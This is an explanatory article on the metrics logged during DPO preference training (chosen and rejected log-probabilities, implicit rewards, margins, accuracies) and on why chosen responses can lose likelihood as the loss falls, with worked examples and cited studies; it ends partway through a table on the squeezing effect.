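# Chosen and rejected log-probabilities during preference training: what they diagnose and how reliably

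## What is recorded during preference training, and what do the numbers mean?

Preference training teaches a language model using comparisons between responses. Each example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w that a person or another model judged better, and a rejected response y_l. This stage usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given responses. During preference training, the software records how probable each response in a pair is under the model. Developers use the resulting curves to judge whether training is going well and to infer specific faults, such as probability shifting to unwanted responses, training that has gone on too long, or mislabeled pairs.

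The curves became routine with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The older method trained a separate reward model on the preference pairs, then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score under it. DPO trains the language model on the pairs directly. It spread quickly, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models that used it or a variant. He also describes preference data that developers built for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 in 2025.

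### From a preference pair to a loss

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A log-probability of −120 nats, which is a probability of about 10⁻⁵², is ordinary for a paragraph of text because the model could have written so many other paragraphs. Changes in log-probability are easier to interpret than levels. For example, a response whose log-probability drops by 20 nats has become nearly 500 million times less likely.

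DPO measures changes against a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. This is normally the SFT model. When the SFT model behind a public dataset was not available, Rafailov and colleagues made a reference by fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In such runs, this fine-tuning has already raised the log-probabilities of the chosen responses before the first preference update.

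The loss comes from an older objective: make the responses score highly under some reward r, minus a penalty, weighted by a setting called beta (β), for drifting from the reference model. For any reward this objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The ideal model takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. It runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead:

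r(x,y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

They then put this into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about raters under which the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt and share the same Z(x), so it cancels. Writing π_θ for the model in training, what remains for each pair is

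margin = β · [log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · [log π_θ(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)]

loss = −log σ(margin)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Beta times the change in a response's log-probability is that response's implicit reward, and the margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption σ(margin) is also a prediction, namely the probability that a rater would pick the chosen response. A margin of 0 predicts a coin flip, 1.0 predicts 73 percent and 3.0 predicts 95 percent.

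At the first step of standard DPO, the model and the reference are identical, so every implicit reward and margin is zero and the loss is −log(1/2) = ln 2, or 0.693, regardless of the data or beta. If a log starts with different values, it is worth checking the set-up before interpreting the curves. The reference may not be the starting model, or dropout (random switching-off of parts of the network) may be making the two disagree.

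The gradient explains what happens after that. Differentiating the loss gives, for one pair,

−β · σ(−margin) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)]

An optimizer moves against this gradient, so the bracket raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor σ(−margin), which Lambert labels "how wrong" in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, scales the update. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 when the margin reaches 1.0 and 0.05 at 3.0. For a pair that the model ranks in the wrong order, with a margin of −3.0, it is 0.95. As the model learns a pair, that pair loses most of its influence on the next update, but never all of it, because the loss approaches zero without reaching it.

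Rafailov and colleagues found that the weight matters. They compared DPO with a method that raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. On summarization, the model trained with this method repeated the word "when" over and over. They attributed this to unconstrained minimization of the rejected likelihood. A log-probability has no lower bound, so without the weight, training can always reduce the loss further by pushing the rejected log-probability lower.

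### The logged quantities and their names

TRL, Hugging Face's training library, logs most of these numbers under names that other tools have partly copied. The table matches each name to its definition above. Each logged value is an average over the pairs in a batch or an evaluation set.

| Quantity | For a single pair | Name in TRL |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-probability | log π_θ of the chosen response | logps/chosen |
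| Rejected log-probability | log π_θ of the rejected response | logps/rejected |
| Chosen implicit reward | β × change in chosen log-probability since the reference | rewards/chosen |
| Rejected implicit reward | β × change in rejected log-probability since the reference | rewards/rejected |
| Margin | chosen reward minus rejected reward | rewards/margins |
| Reward accuracy | 1 if the margin is positive, otherwise 0 | rewards/accuracies |
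| Ranking accuracy | 1 if the chosen response is at least as probable as the rejected one, otherwise 0 | not among the standard metrics |

TRL also records logits/chosen and logits/rejected, which are averages of the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities. They are not log-probabilities, so none of the formulas above apply to them. The RL library AReaL calls the corresponding reward metrics dpo/chosen_reward, dpo/rejected_reward, dpo/reward_margin and dpo/reward_accuracy, according to its *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*.

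The word "reward" causes confusion because the logged values are changes in log-probability multiplied by beta, not scores from a judge of quality. In the Hugging Face forum thread *DPO*, a newcomer asked what it could mean that rewards/chosen had risen to 15 while rewards/rejected had fallen to −35. If the run used TRL's default beta of 0.1, the chosen responses had gained 150 nats on average and the rejected ones had lost 350. Rewards also have an upper limit, because a log-probability cannot rise above zero. At that beta, a chosen response that starts at −60 nats can reach a reward of at most +6.0, whereas a rejected response's reward can fall indefinitely.

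The chosen log-probability that Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* reports is summed over the tokens in each response, then averaged over pairs. The current documentation is easy to misread because it describes logps/chosen as the average log-probability of the tokens in the chosen completion, which sounds like an average per token. An earlier version states that DPO sums over the tokens, and a published training log supports this. The page for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta*, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from 2023, lists metrics for every hundredth training step. Between step 100 and the end of training, the average chosen log-probability on the evaluation pairs fell from −253.8 to −299.5, and the chosen reward fell from 0.04 to −4.52. The reward's drop of 4.56 is exactly a tenth of the log-probability's drop of 45.6, so both come from whole-response sums and beta was 0.1.

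*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes reward accuracy from ranking accuracy. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has become more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model. Ranking accuracy is the share in which the trained model gives the chosen response the higher probability. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, because people sample text from the trained model and not from its ratio to a reference, but they do not recommend it as a measure of quality. On common preference datasets, most of the preference-tuned models they tested had a ranking accuracy below 60 percent.

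### Very different curves can give the same loss

Only the margin enters the loss. At a beta of 0.1, a pair reaches a margin of 3.0 if the chosen response's log-probability rises by 15 nats and the rejected one's falls by 15. The margin is also 3.0 if the chosen stays put and the rejected falls by 30, or if they fall by 20 and 50, or by 100 and 130. The loss is 0.049 and the gradient weight 0.047 in each case. The loss curve therefore doesn't show whether the model has become more likely to write the chosen responses or less likely to write either.

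This is possible because Z(x) cancels. Adding the same amount to both implicit rewards leaves the predicted preference unchanged, so the comparison in the data does not determine the level of the two curves. The probabilities of all possible responses must still sum to one, so if both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses gain it, but the pair's metrics do not show which ones.

The DPO gradient pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected response's down with equal weight, but the two responses share the model's parameters, so an update meant for one also moves the other. The form of the gradient therefore doesn't determine the level of either log-probability. Hugging Face now warns users that DPO typically widens the gap more by lowering the log-probabilities of rejected responses than by raising those of chosen ones. When the chosen log-probability falls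 as the loss improves, this is called likelihood displacement.

### Three pairs, worked through

To see how the metrics differ, suppose a dataset has three pairs, beta is 0.1, and training changes the log-probabilities as follows.

| Pair | Before (chosen, rejected) | After (chosen, rejected) | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −120, −118 | −140, −168 | −2.0 | −5.0 | 3.0 | 0.049 |
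| B | −150, −110 | −155, −125 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| C | −60, −60 | −55, −65 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| Mean | −110, −96 | −116.7, −119.3 | −0.67 | −2.33 | 1.67 | 0.225 |

In pair A, the log-probability of the chosen response fell by 20 nats and that of the rejected response fell by 50. Multiplying these changes by beta gives rewards of −2.0 and −5.0, so the margin is 3.0. Pair A has the lowest loss of the three pairs, even though its chosen response lost more log-probability than the other two chosen responses did.

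B and C have the same margin, loss and gradient weight (0.27). In C, the chosen response became more likely during training, and its log-probability is now 10 nats higher than the rejected response's. In B, the chosen response became less likely and its log-probability is still 30 nats lower, so the model is about ten trillion times more likely to produce the exact rejected response than the exact chosen one. B's gap was 40 nats in the reference model, and training closed only 10 of them. Closing the other 30 would require a margin of 4.0, at which point the pair's gradient weight would be only 0.02.

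All three margins are positive, so reward accuracy is 100 percent. Ranking accuracy rose from one third before training to two thirds after it. The initial one third comes from C, because Chen and colleagues' definition counts its tie as correct.

The TRL curves show only the bottom row and the 100 percent figure. The mean chosen reward of −0.67 suggests that chosen responses became somewhat less likely, which is true of A and, to a lesser extent, B, but not of C. The mean would be the same if all three chosen responses had lost about 7 nats, a situation that might need to be handled differently. The mean raw log-probabilities are also misleading. On average, the chosen responses started 14 nats behind the rejected ones and finished almost 3 ahead, largely because A's rejected response became far less likely. This makes it look as if training corrected the ranking, but B's rejected response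 is still more likely than its chosen one.

Even the mean loss can't be calculated from the mean margin. Three pairs that each had a margin of 1.67 would have a mean loss of 0.173, not 0.225, because a pair with a margin below the mean raises the loss more than a pair equally far above it lowers the loss. Most of these problems are easy to fix. The trainer already computes the values for each pair before averaging them, and a histogram of the chosen rewards, or a list of the pairs with the highest and lowest, would show how A, B and C differ.

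### Length, and whether to sum or average

Long responses have lower log-probabilities because they have more tokens to add up. Chen and colleagues note that chosen responses are usually longer, which lowers ranking accuracy for reasons unrelated to preference. If the chosen response in pair B has 100 tokens and the rejected response has 50, the same model gives the chosen response a lower sum (−155 against −125) but a higher average per token (−1.55 against −2.50). On one evaluation dataset, Chen and colleagues measured the ranking accuracy of a DPO-trained Zephyr model at 42 percent with sums and 54 percent with averages. They doubt that the averaged figure means much in practice, because there is no clear way to sample from a length-normalized likelihood.

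Implicit rewards subtract the reference model's log-probability for the same response, which removes the baseline effect of length, but changes from that baseline still add up over tokens. With β = 0.1, if every token loses 0.1 nats relative to the reference, a 30-token response has a reward of −0.3 and a 300-token response has a reward of −3.0, so long responses dominate the batch averages. Length can also create a margin when the per-token changes are equal. If a pair's chosen response has 200 tokens, its rejected response has 500, and both lose 0.1 nats per token, the margin is 3.0 when computed from sums and 0 when computed from per-token averages.

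Some methods deliberately average log-probabilities over the tokens in a response. SimPO, a variant without a reference model, uses this average as its implicit reward, according to PyTorch's code documentation. TRL has a length-normalized version of the DPO loss called sigmoid_norm, and it also averages over tokens for identity preference optimization, an alternative to DPO. NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL* describes a switch that turns averaging on or off within the preference loss. A margin of 0.5 may be small under one of these settings and very large under another, so a plotted margin is almost impossible to interpret without the loss type.

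Truncation is a less obvious source of distortion. By default, TRL keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each tokenized sequence, so the logged log-probability of a long response covers only the part before the cut. If the two responses differ mainly in their endings, the metrics reflect little of what the rater was judging.

### The choice of beta

Beta affects the readings both by converting nats into rewards, as a multiplier, and by influencing how far training moves the model. For the same trained model and the same three pairs, setting beta to 0.5 in the formula would multiply every reward by five and make the margins 15, 5 and 5. Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy would not change, because they depend only on signs.

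In an actual run, changing beta would also change where the model ends up. To bring a pair to a margin of 3.0, training must widen the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses by 60 nats at a beta of 0.05, by 30 at 0.1 and by 6 at 0.5. A higher beta means less drift for the same loss, which is why the documentation describes it as a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarizing Reddit posts. AReaL gives 0.05 to 0.5 as the typical range, and NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* reports good results between 0.1 and 1.0 and occasionally at 5.0.

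NVIDIA's guide says that a larger difference between the mean chosen and rejected rewards is better. Earlier TRL documentation said that a rising margin meant the model was generating better responses, but the current version no longer includes that sentence. Whether or not a larger margin is better within a run, this can't hold between runs with different betas, because the rewards are multiplied by beta. Dividing them by beta converts them back to nats, which at least makes the amount of movement from the reference model comparable.

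### Training pairs and held-out pairs

All of these metrics can be computed on the pairs the model is training on or on held-out pairs, and the results can differ greatly. The Zephyr run made three passes over its data. Near the end of the first pass, when the model was still seeing each training pair for the first time, the training loss was 0.50 and the held-out loss was 0.53. A hundred steps later, just into the second pass, the training loss was 0.09 and the held-out loss was 0.54. The training loss fell because the model had already trained on those pairs, not because it had become better at the task in general. By the last steps the training loss was about 0.005, so the average gradient weight on training pairs was at most about half a percent.

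At that point, held-out reward accuracy was 78 percent and the mean margin was 3.8. Both seemed healthy, but the loss was 0.75, worse than the 0.693 that the untouched reference model gets by construction. Ranking a pair correctly can lower its loss by at most 0.693 from that starting point, whereas the loss on a wrongly ranked pair is roughly the size of its negative margin. If 78 of 100 pairs had a margin of +5.8 and the other 22 a margin of −3.3, the mean margin would be 3.8 and the loss 0.74. Something like this must have happened, with the model ranking a minority of pairs wrongly by large margins. A second Zephyr run on the same preference dataset, Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, had a lower evaluation loss, 0.55, with a mean margin of only 0.66 and a slightly lower accuracy, 74 percent.

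Held-out pairs also have the practical advantage of staying the same throughout training. Raw log-probabilities on training batches vary with the length of the responses, so much of their movement has nothing to do with the model. On a fixed held-out set, a change in logps/chosen reflects a change in the model. The set still needs to be large enough to show small changes in accuracy. Every accuracy in the first Zephyr log is a multiple of 1/64, so the smallest step the curve can show is, after rounding, a rise from 78 to 80 percent.

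## Why can the chosen response become less likely while the loss improves?

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term likelihood displacement and defined it at two levels. A dataset shows displacement if training lowers both the preference loss and the mean log-probability of the chosen responses. A single pair shows it if the log-probability of its chosen response is lower after training than before. In the three-pair example, A and B show displacement and C does not. The dataset as a whole also shows it, because the mean chosen log-probability fell from −110 to −116.7.

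The definition concerns training pairs, but the same fall appears on held-out pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell on a test set. Reward accuracy does not detect this. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that both responses may lose probability even when the ratio of chosen to rejected probability rises, as intended.

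### One update moves both responses

The mechanism is visible in a single training step. Write g_w for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, and g_l for the gradient of the rejected response's. One step of gradient descent on one pair changes the parameters by

Δθ = C · (g_w − g_l)

where C is the learning rate times β times σ(−margin), which is always positive. For a small step, a response's log-probability changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with Δθ:

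change in chosen log-probability ≈ C · (‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩)

change in rejected log-probability ≈ C · (⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖²)

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) derived these equations in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* and called the effect gradient entanglement, because each response's change depends on the other's gradient. The inner product ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is large when the parameter changes that make one response more likely also make the other more likely. The chosen log-probability rises only if this inner product is smaller than the squared norm of the chosen gradient. If it is larger, the part of the update that lowers the rejected response also lowers the chosen one, by more than the rest of the update raises it.

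Suppose the squared norms are 4 for the chosen gradient and 9 for the rejected one, and their inner product is 5. In multiples of C, the chosen log-probability changes by 4 − 5 = −1 and the rejected one by 5 − 9 = −4. The gap between them grows by 3, so the margin rises and the loss falls, although both responses have become less likely. The table compares this case with two others.

| Chosen squared norm | Rejected squared norm | Inner product | Chosen change | Rejected change | Change in the gap |
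|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 | +9 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

If the gradients overlap less, the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. Swapping the two norms makes both more likely. A small step can't make the chosen response less likely and the rejected one more likely. That would require the inner product of the gradients to exceed both squared norms, but it can't exceed the product of the norms (6 in this example). For the same reason, the chosen response can become less likely only if the rejected gradient is longer than the chosen one.

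Yuan and colleagues observed that the rejected response's gradient is often longer than the chosen response's. One likely reason is that a token's gradient shrinks as the model's probability for that token approaches one, so a rejected response with many unlikely tokens tends to have a longer gradient than a chosen response the model already learned during SFT. Response length may also contribute, since a response's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. Beta and the learning rate affect only C, so they change the size of the step but not whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely in that step.

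Yuan and colleagues showed in simplified settings that the inner product grows as the two responses share more tokens. *DPO-Shift* gives an example in which the chosen response is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the rejected one is "Dan got coke out of the cooler." Most of what makes one of these sentences likely also makes the other likely. But individual tokens can have small or negative inner products even when the inner product for the whole responses is large and positive.

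Whether the chosen response becomes less likely depends on the model as well as the preference data. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries, and plotted the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected summaries in evaluation pairs over 5,000 steps. Both curves rose overall for Mistral, especially towards the end, but fell for Llama. In each run the two curves moved up and down together from step to step while the gap between them widened. Mistral's rejected summaries therefore became more likely too, which would be a problem if the purpose of training was to stop the model from writing such responses.

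*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended the condition to losses that put different weights on raising the chosen response (d_w) and lowering the rejected one (d_l). DPO weights them equally, so its ratio d_w/d_l is 1. When the gradients have a positive inner product, the chosen response's probability holds steady or rises while the rejected one's falls only if the ratio lies within a certain band. In the example with squared norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the band runs from 1.25 to 1.8. DPO's ratio is below it, so both probabilities fall, whereas a ratio of 2 would make both rise. The band narrows as the gradients become more closely aligned. In the paper's fine-tuning runs, inner products were typically positive, and DPO frequently lowered both probabilities on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model.

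*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a similar condition for probabilities instead of log-probabilities, which also depends on the starting probabilities. A small change in a probability is roughly the probability times the change in its logarithm. If a one-word chosen answer starts at 0.40 and the rejected answer at 0.01, log-probability changes of −0.01 and −0.04 lower their probabilities by about 0.004 and 0.0004. The chosen answer loses ten times as much probability, even though its log-probability falls by less.

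These conditions describe one small step on one pair. Real runs use batches of pairs and adaptive optimizers, and Chen, Wu and colleagues use their equations to work out the direction of movement, not to predict whole curves. But the direction can be very persistent. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR with DPO for four epochs (passes over the data). Of the chosen responses that had become less likely by the end of the first epoch, 99.63 percent kept becoming less likely in every later epoch.

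*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the squeezing effect, in which probability moves to the output that was already most likely, to prediction errors that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. Ordinary gradient descent shrinks errors fastest in those directions. Pushing a response down reverses the sign of the update, so the errors grow fastest there instead.

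### What makes two responses similar inside the model

Gradient entanglement does not explain which features of a pair cause the overlap. Earlier work attributed the drop in the chosen response's probability to long responses, interactions between many training pairs, limited model capacity, and the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues removed most of these factors by training small models with DPO on a single prompt with single-token answers. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answers were words such as "Yes" and "No". The probability of the chosen token still dropped by at least 0.21 in every run. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to a low of 0.03, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

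Their explanation uses two kinds of vector. The network computes a hidden embedding h from the text so far, and scores each candidate next token by the inner product of h with that token's unembedding vector. If W_w and W_l are the unembeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens, DPO moves h in the direction W_w − W_l. This changes the score of every token z by an amount proportional to ⟨W_z, W_w − W_l⟩. Because probabilities must sum to one, a token gains probability only if the change in its score exceeds the probability-weighted average change.

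Suppose there are only three tokens, with unembeddings (1, 1) for the chosen token, (2, 0) for the rejected token and (−1, 2) for the third, and that training changes only h. The update moves h in the direction (−1, 1), which leaves the chosen token's score unchanged, lowers the rejected token's by 2 and raises the third token's by 3. If their probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the probability-weighted average score change is +0.2. Subtracting this average from each score change gives log-probability changes in the proportions −0.2, −2.2 and +2.8. The chosen token has become more likely relative to the rejected one, as intended, but both have lost probability to the third token.

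Razin and colleagues' first theorem generalizes this. For a single pair of one-token responses, the rate of change of the chosen log-probability is more negative the larger this quantity is:

⟨W_w, W_l⟩ + Σ_z π_θ(z|x) · ⟨W_z, W_w − W_l⟩

where the sum runs over all other tokens. The first term measures the similarity of the two responses, and the second measures how much the update helps their competitors. Training also adjusts the unembeddings themselves in a way that favors the chosen token, so the chosen token does not fall every time this quantity is positive. By the second theorem, the log-probabilities of the other tokens change in proportion to ⟨W_z, W_w − W_l⟩, apart from a term that is the same for all of them. The tokens that gain most therefore don't have to resemble the chosen one.

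Longer responses have one hidden embedding for each token the model predicts, and the third theorem combines their effects. It starts with a weighted sum of the inner products between every embedding in the chosen response and every embedding in the rejected one, then subtracts a similar sum for the chosen response's embeddings with one another. The larger the difference, the more strongly training pushes down the chosen response's probability. This has the same form as the gradient condition, which compares an inner product with a squared norm, and it is the gradient condition when only the gradients of the unembeddings are counted.

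The weights in these sums lie between −2 and 2 and depend on the model's next-token probabilities. Razin and colleagues found that they were mostly positive across the models and datasets they checked. Setting all of them to 1 gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

H_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected response. The score is the inner product of H_w and H_l minus ‖H_w‖², and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's likelihood. For example, if the inner product is 5, ‖H_w‖² is 4 and ‖H_l‖² is 9, the score is 5 − 4 = 1. If the rater had preferred the other response, the score would be 5 − 9 = −4.

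The theory assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding directly, as a free parameter. In a real network, shared weights produce the embeddings, so changing the embedding for one piece of text also changes those for many others. CHES ignores these interactions as well as the variation in the weights. Chen, Wu and colleagues provide some independent support for concentrating on the output end of the network, since they found that output-layer gradients on Mistral-7B gave nearly the same band as full gradients. It matters more whether CHES scores predict what happens when all the parameters train together.

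### Testing the score on real preference data

To test this, Razin and colleagues computed the CHES score of every pair in UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, two public preference datasets, for three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked the pairs by score and selected 512 around each of the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. They trained a fresh copy of the model with DPO on each subset and measured the change in the mean log-probability of that subset's chosen responses.

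For every model trained on UltraFeedback, the higher a subset's CHES score percentile, the more the log-probability of its chosen responses fell. In the lowest-scoring subsets, it rose. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm, and with identity preference optimization in place of DPO.

Two other measures of similarity failed the same test. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, adjusted for length. Pal and colleagues suggested in 2024 that pairs with a low edit distance cause displacement. The other was the inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings. When Razin and colleagues selected subsets by either measure, chosen responses became more likely in almost all of them, and the few decreases were small.

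The gradient condition suggests why these measures might fail. Both are symmetric, so they give a pair the same score whichever response the rater preferred. But as the table above shows, swapping the chosen and rejected responses can turn a fall in the chosen response's log-probability into a rise. CHES is asymmetric because it subtracts only the chosen response's squared norm.

Length may account for part of CHES's success. Hidden embeddings in current models tend to point in broadly similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99 percent of the inner products between the embeddings of different responses were positive. A long rejected response therefore adds many positive terms to the score, and Razin and colleagues noticed that in high-scoring pairs the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. Neither rival measure shows how well comparing lengths alone would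 have done. In a later experiment on refusals, Razin and colleagues switched to a length-normalized version of the score to avoid introducing a length bias when they filtered the data.

The test also compares groups of pairs and measures displacement on the same pairs the model trained on. It is good evidence that the score can identify the parts of a dataset most responsible for displacement, but weaker evidence about how a given pair will behave in a full run, where thousands of other pairs also influence the model. Developers have to recompute the score for each model, which requires a forward pass over the dataset but no training. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports a time of about 50 minutes for UltraFeedback on eight Nvidia H100 processors.

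Similarity between the chosen and rejected responses remains the leading explanation for displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews several studies that support this explanation and notes that they measured similarity in different ways. The choice of measure matters when filtering data, because edit distance and CHES performed so differently.

Other pairs in the dataset can also lower a chosen response's likelihood. For example, raters may have preferred the response in one comparison and rejected it in another. Razin and colleagues proved that additional pairs can add to the fall when their preferences are quite different from those in the original pair. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO raises the likelihood of a response that appears in many comparisons if its true chance of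 winning is higher than the chance implied by the current model. If a response wins 60 percent of its comparisons but the model's implicit rewards predict 75 percent, training will tend to lower its likelihood, even though it wins more often than it loses.

### The average change in log-probability cannot be positive

There is another reason to expect log-probabilities to fall, which doesn't depend on how similar the responses are. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, considered responses sampled from the reference model and averaged the change in their log-probabilities:

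average of log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over y sampled from π_ref = −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

The KL divergence on the right measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise, so the average is zero at the start of training and negative as soon as the model's distribution changes, whatever the training method. For example, suppose the reference model has two possible responses with probabilities of 0.5 each, and training changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The log-probabilities change by +0.47 and −0.92, an average of −0.22. Both probabilities changed by 0.3, but a decrease changes the logarithm more than an equal increase does.

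For on-policy pairs, this constrains the chosen and rejected responses together. If both responses in each pair are independent samples from the reference model, the mean chosen reward and the mean rejected reward must add up to −2β times the mean KL divergence. With a mean margin of M, the mean chosen reward is

M/2 − β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

The chosen responses can therefore become more likely on average, but only while the model stays close enough to the reference. At a beta of 0.1 and a mean margin of 1.0, they become less likely on average once the KL divergence exceeds 5 nats. This holds for fresh samples but not exactly for the training pairs, because training has fitted the model to those responses. It also fails if developers select among the samples, for instance by keeping only the best and worst of several responses. The limit doesn't apply to off-policy responses, which can become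 more likely while the reference model's own samples become less likely.

The argument is stronger for a model first trained with SFT on the chosen responses, as Rafailov and colleagues recommended in the original DPO paper. If SFT worked perfectly, the reference model's responses would have the same distribution as the chosen ones. An average over chosen responses would then be an average over the reference model's samples, so the mean chosen reward would be −β · KL and could only fall. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues concluded that one should expect chosen likelihoods to decline in this common set-up.

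Their experiments with Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR fit the argument. When they ran SFT before DPO, the implicit rewards of both responses declined while the margin grew. When they skipped SFT, the average reward had little discernible trend and the chosen rewards stayed above zero. Real SFT only approximates the distribution of chosen responses, so the argument doesn't determine how far the chosen reward should fall in a given run. But it means that some decline is normal after SFT on the same chosen responses and isn't enough on its own to suggest a fault in the data.

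SFT can't be the whole explanation. In the single-prompt experiments, Razin and colleagues also found displacement in base models that had not gone through SFT. And in the percentile test, the same model's chosen responses became more or less likely depending on which pairs it trained on, which is hard to explain by a shared baseline.

### What the loss permits at its optimum

Pipano and colleagues analyzed the end point of training rather than the steps toward it. The usual derivation of DPO starts from an objective that penalizes drift from the reference model over all possible responses. They proved that the same loss also follows from an objective that penalizes drift only on responses in the dataset, so a response outside the dataset can gain probability with no penalty on its own drift.

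Every response in the dataset can become less likely, including the chosen ones. The penalty on a dataset response is π · log(π/π_ref), which is smallest when π is 1/e, or about 37 percent, of π_ref. Suppose that, for a given prompt, some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as any inside it. Moving probability to that response doesn't lower the reward, and it reduces the penalty until the dataset responses have fallen to 37 percent of their reference probabilities. Any optimal solution gives them that probability or less, so their log-probabilities fall by at least 1 nat. An outside response with a high enough reward is easy to find, because a dataset typically contains only two of the countless possible responses to a prompt.

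So the DPO loss doesn't guarantee the protection against drift that its derivation suggests. However, the result concerns optimal solutions, and Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't account for the optimizer or training dynamics. It also gives only a minimum for the fall at such an optimum, and 1 nat is small compared with the 45.6 nats that the chosen evaluation responses lost on average in the Zephyr run.

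## Where does the lost probability go, and when does that do harm?

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 under the reference model, and the only preference pair ranks the first above the second. The DPO loss approaches zero if training moves these probabilities toward 0.2, 0 and 0.8. The chosen response then loses a third of its probability and the rejected response loses all of it, and the lost probability goes to the third response, which no rater compared with anything. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses this example in a study of programming models. Training has helped if the third response is a faster program than the chosen one and has done harm if it is a program that fails its tests, but the chosen and rejected curves would be identical in both cases.

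*Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirmed in experiments that the probability lost by both the chosen and rejected responses shifts to responses outside the preference data. With real text, the amounts are tiny. A chosen response with a log-probability of −120 nats is already so improbable that dropping to −140 frees up almost nothing. Nearly all the probability was on unlogged responses before training and still is afterwards. The fall matters because the same changes in next-token probabilities affect many other responses, including ones the model is likely to write.

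Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. They found it hard to describe in general which kinds of long responses will gain probability.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that during DPO every full response they tracked eventually became less likely, even paraphrases of the chosen responses. Their explanation starts from the softmax function, which converts a model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities that sum to one.

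Suppose training pushes down a single token y and adjusts only the last layer of the network. The derivative of log p_y with respect to a token's score is 1 − p_y for y itself and −p_i for any other token i. A gradient step that lowers log p_y therefore changes the scores by

change in z_y = −s · (1 − p_y)

change in z_i = +s · p_i, for every other token

where s is positive and grows with the learning rate and the size of the network's internal features. Every other token's score rises, but in proportion to the probability it already has, so the most likely token's score rises most.

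Suppose four tokens, A, B, C and D, have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and s is 1. Pushing down D changes their scores by +0.70, +0.20, +0.09 and −0.99. The table compares the resulting probabilities with those from pushing down A instead.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
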